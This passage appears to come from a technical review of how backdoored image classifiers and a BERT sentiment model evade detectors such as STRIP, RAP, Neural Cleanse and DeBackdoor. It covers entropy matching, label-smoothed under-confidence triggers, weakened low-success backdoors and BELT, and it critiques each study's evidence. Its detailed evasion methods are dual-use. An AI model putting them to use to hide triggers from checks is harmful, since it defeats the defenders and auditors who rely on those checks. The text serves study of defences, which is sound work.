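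Entropy matching lowered clean accuracy from 99.12% to 97.36% and attack success from 99.97% to 95.16%. The error rate on clean digits tripled, from 0.88% to 2.64%, which an owner with labeled test digits could notice. The owner might also find the backdoor by comparing the weights in memory with a stored copy of the model.

Costales and colleagues tested entropy matching only on MNIST, and they plot the overlapping distributions but do not report STRIP's false acceptance rate. Their result shows that an attacker can defeat Gao and colleagues' reply, but what the attacker would have to give up on larger image tasks is unknown.

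### Backdoors trained to be unsure

Peng and colleagues, who later retitled their paper *Under-confidence Backdoors*, reduced the model's confidence in the target class by giving only some of the stamped training images the target label. As explained in the theory section, a model that can't tell those images from the other stamped images does best by dividing its probability between the target and the true class.

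The table shows results for this "label-smoothed" attack with three kinds of trigger. The first number is the share of triggered images that STRIP missed when it rejected 1% of clean images, and the second is the attack success rate.

| Dataset | BadNets | SIG | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% / 98.79% | 98.7% / 94.32% | 99.7% / 100% |
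| GTSRB | 98.85% / 100% | 100% / 98.56% | 100% / 99.64% |
| CelebA | 98.8% / 99.98% | 99.95% / 96.67% | 100% / 99.77% |

With BadNets triggers on MNIST, STRIP's false acceptance rate rose from 0% for the ordinary attack to 99.6%. It flagged 0.4% of the triggered digits and 1% of the clean ones, which is worse than random selection. The change on CIFAR-10 means little because STRIP already missed at least 97% of images from the ordinary attacks. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 percentage points.

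The success rates were measured on images that carried four triggers at once, which for BadNets means a checkerboard in every corner. With a single trigger, the target class received an average probability of only about 50% in most cases. Success generally increased with the number of triggers, and Peng and colleagues considered it acceptable in most cases with two triggers.

Using several triggers also restores some of the confidence that the attack was meant to remove. Suppose each trigger alone gives the target class a probability of 60% on images that otherwise look nothing like it. Under the paper's formula for combining triggers, two triggers give 1 − 0.4² = 84% and four give 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97%.

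The paper reports success rates for images with four triggers, but doesn't state how many triggers the images in the STRIP test had. If they had only one, the high miss rates and the high success rates apply to different inputs. Measuring both on the same images would show whether the attack achieves both at once.

Neural Cleanse still found some of the smoothed backdoors. It gives each class an anomaly index, and values above 2 usually count as suspicious. For BadNets, smoothing reduced the target class's index from 5.75 to 3.93 on CIFAR-10, from 5.94 to 3.83 on traffic signs and from 4.77 to 2.16 on faces, all still above the threshold. On MNIST, the index fell from 2.20 to 1.73, and another class now had the smallest reconstructed trigger. The smoothed SIG and WaNet attacks stayed below 2 on every dataset, but so did most of the unsmoothed versions.

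Smoothing may also hide poisoned samples from anyone inspecting the training losses. If 60% of the stamped images have the target label, the best-fitting model has a loss of about 0.51 on those images, well above the near-zero loss that exposes ordinary poison. These samples are still mislabelled, however, so comparing their labels with the predictions of an outside model such as CLIP might reveal them. Peng and colleagues tested neither approach.

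### Making triggered reviews look like clean ones

RAP detects triggered text by adding a special word that lowers the model's confidence on clean texts but hardly affects it on triggered ones. In *Backdoor Attack against NLP models with Robustness-Aware Perturbation defense*, Shaik, Ceron Viveros and Addluri (2022) trained a BERT model so that an extra word also lowered its confidence on triggered film reviews, but not enough to change the prediction. For example, if the model's confidence on a triggered review falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the model still predicts "positive" and RAP classifies the review as clean.

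They report that RAP's false acceptance rate rose from 16.5% to between 70.3% and 95.9%, depending on the attack version. RAP rejected 4% to 5% of clean reviews in each case, and the model's clean accuracy was 93%.

The 16.5% was the lowest of four miss rates for the same backdoor without any adaptation. In the other three runs, where one stage of training was longer or shorter, RAP missed 91.4%, 96.5% and 98% of triggered reviews. Compared with any of those, the adaptation would have made little difference or even seemed to help the defender. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that RAP is sensitive to the length of training than that the adaptation works.

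Shaik and colleagues also don't report attack success. The false acceptance rate counts only triggered reviews that the model still assigns to the protected class, so it wouldn't show whether the trigger had become less reliable.

They suggest that defenders make two versions of the model by changing its word embeddings, so that the special word lowers confidence on clean reviews in the first version, as in RAP, and raises it in the second. A review from the adapted attack would lose confidence in both. They didn't test this. They acknowledge that it is hard to raise the confidence of a well-trained model, and a clean review that starts at 99% has almost no room to rise. An attacker who knew about the second version could also train against it.

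### Backdoors that usually fail

An attacker can also let the trigger fail on most inputs. In *Low-ASR Backdoors* (ASR is the attack success rate), Riaz and Yu (2026) studied a dishonest supplier who weakens a working backdoor before delivering the model. The supplier keeps a copy, privately tests triggered inputs on it, and submits only one that works. Because the attacker needs only one success, the backdoor can be too weak to produce the pattern across many inputs that a defender needs to detect it.

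They tested the idea on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, using patches and blended pictures as triggers. STRIP, Neural Cleanse, FreeEagle (which looks for a class that dominates the network's internal responses) and DeBackdoor (which searches for a trigger and estimates how reliably it works) all detected the ordinary backdoors but missed the weakened ones. Clean accuracy stayed about the same. On CIFAR-10, FreeEagle's anomaly score fell from 2.511 for the ordinary backdoor to 0.219 for the weakened one, below its alarm threshold of 1. The table shows DeBackdoor's scores, where 1 means a trigger that always works.

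| Dataset | Clean model | Ordinary backdoor | Weakened backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| GTSRB | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

The weakened models scored slightly higher than the clean ones on all three datasets. The gap could be a remaining trace of the backdoor or ordinary variation between models. A defender would need scores from many clean models to tell which. DeBackdoor also missed weakened versions of WaNet and of LIRA, an attack that generates a different faint pattern for each image.

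STRIP's failure is harder to interpret. If a trigger usually fails, most triggered images keep their correct prediction, and accepting them does no harm. STRIP's detection rate on the few triggered images that are classified as the target class matters more, but Riaz and Yu don't report it separately in their main results. They do show that the weakened triggers lose their effect quickly when the image is disturbed, so STRIP might miss many of those images too.

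Evidence that the weakened backdoor remains useful comes from counting the small, calculated changes needed to move an image into the target class. Clean images needed about 30 on average, while triggered images that the weakened model still classified as something else needed about two.

This suggests that the model still leans towards the target class when the trigger is present. But the main comparison is between images with the trigger and images without it, so the difference may not come entirely from the backdoor. Testing triggered images on a clean model would show how much the backdoor contributes. Even if it accounts for the whole difference, a defender can't use this measurement directly, because it requires the trigger.

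Weakening the trigger also removes much of a backdoor's appeal, because the attacker must run a search for each use, whereas an ordinary trigger works on almost any input without further effort. Gao and colleagues note that an attacker who only wants to change the prediction for a particular input may prefer an adversarial example, which is an input altered to mislead a model and requires no tampering with training. With a weakened backdoor, however, the search should be shorter and its result may be more robust. In one test, reducing the image's colour depth and blurring it reversed 80% of the adversarial examples but almost none of the backdoor's successes.

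### Whether several tests together help

None of these studies reports error rates for combined detectors, but the individual results indicate when combining them would help. If a defender runs two tests that each reject 1% of clean inputs, and rejects any input that either test flags, the combination rejects up to 2% of clean inputs. It catches more attacks than either test alone only if the two tests miss different attacks.

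Other tests can sometimes catch attacks that evade one confidence test. On traffic signs, STRIP missed 98.85% of images from the smoothed BadNets attack, but Neural Cleanse would have flagged the model. Brightening images can catch source-specific triggers that blending tests such as STRIP miss. PSBD, which uses dropout to test training data, found nearly all the poisoned CIFAR-10 samples from Adaptive-Blend, an attack that leaves some trigger-stamped images with their correct labels.

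The weakened backdoors are a counterexample, because all four detectors missed them. The detectors calculate different things, but each depends on the trigger working consistently. Adding more tests with the same requirement would add false alarms without making these backdoors easier to find. Even when they work, some combinations would also lead a defender to discard many good models, for example if the defender acted on every alarm from Neural Cleanse.

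A combined defence should be tested against an attacker who knows all of its parts. Gao and colleagues tested STRIP against an informed attacker, but the check on clean entropy that they added failed against the next attack, which was designed with that check in mind. Tang and colleagues assumed from the start that the attacker might know their defence. Their attacker could supply training data but couldn't control training or see the model's weights, so the results may not hold for a dishonest supplier like the one Riaz and Yu describe.

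### Whether hiding always costs reliability

An attack that aims for low confidence is more likely to fail on some triggered images. If only one other class has a significant probability, a target probability of 0.6 corresponds to a logit margin of 0.41, compared with 6.9 for a probability of 0.999. Suppose the margin varies between triggered images according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An average margin of 0.41 then gives an attack success rate of about 66%, while an average of 6.9 gives practically 100%. With a standard deviation of 0.2, an average margin of 0.41 gives a success rate of about 98%. Low confidence therefore reduces the success rate only slightly if the attacker can make the margin nearly the same on every image.

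Gao and colleagues argue that evading STRIP reduces an attacker's success. Their evidence is a patch with 90% transparency, which lowered attack success from 100% to 99.93% and raised STRIP's false acceptance rate from 0% to 0.10%. If this test used 2,000 triggered images, as their main tests did, 0.10% is two images, which is too few to establish a trade-off. Their own entropy manipulation also made the scores overlap almost completely while lowering attack success by only 0.05 percentage points.

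Entropy matching most clearly weakens the attack, reducing its success by almost five points. Label smoothing also appears to weaken the attack when the number of triggers is the same. A single smoothed trigger was less reliable than a single ordinary one, and the smoothed attack with four triggers was only about as successful as the ordinary attack with one. A source-specific trigger, in contrast, works on fewer kinds of input, which doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants to change the predictions for stop signs.

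*BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that attack success doesn't have to fall. Many defences depend on approximate copies of the trigger, such as a reconstructed pattern or the faded version left by blending. BELT trains the model to ignore these copies and respond only to a nearly exact trigger. Qiu and colleagues report that it helped four older attacks evade seven defences with almost no loss of attack success or clean accuracy.

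The drawback is that changes to the trigger can disable the backdoor. A backdoor's *exclusivity* measures this sensitivity on a scale from 0% to 100%. At 0%, even a heavily distorted trigger still works. When exclusivity is very high, even minor changes can disable the trigger, and at 100% only the exact original works.

Someone who submits image files directly can reproduce a trigger pixel for pixel, perhaps with almost no effort. A sticker on a real stop sign looks different to a camera at every distance and in every light, so the same backdoor could often fail on the road. An attack success rate measured with perfect digital triggers would not include those failures.
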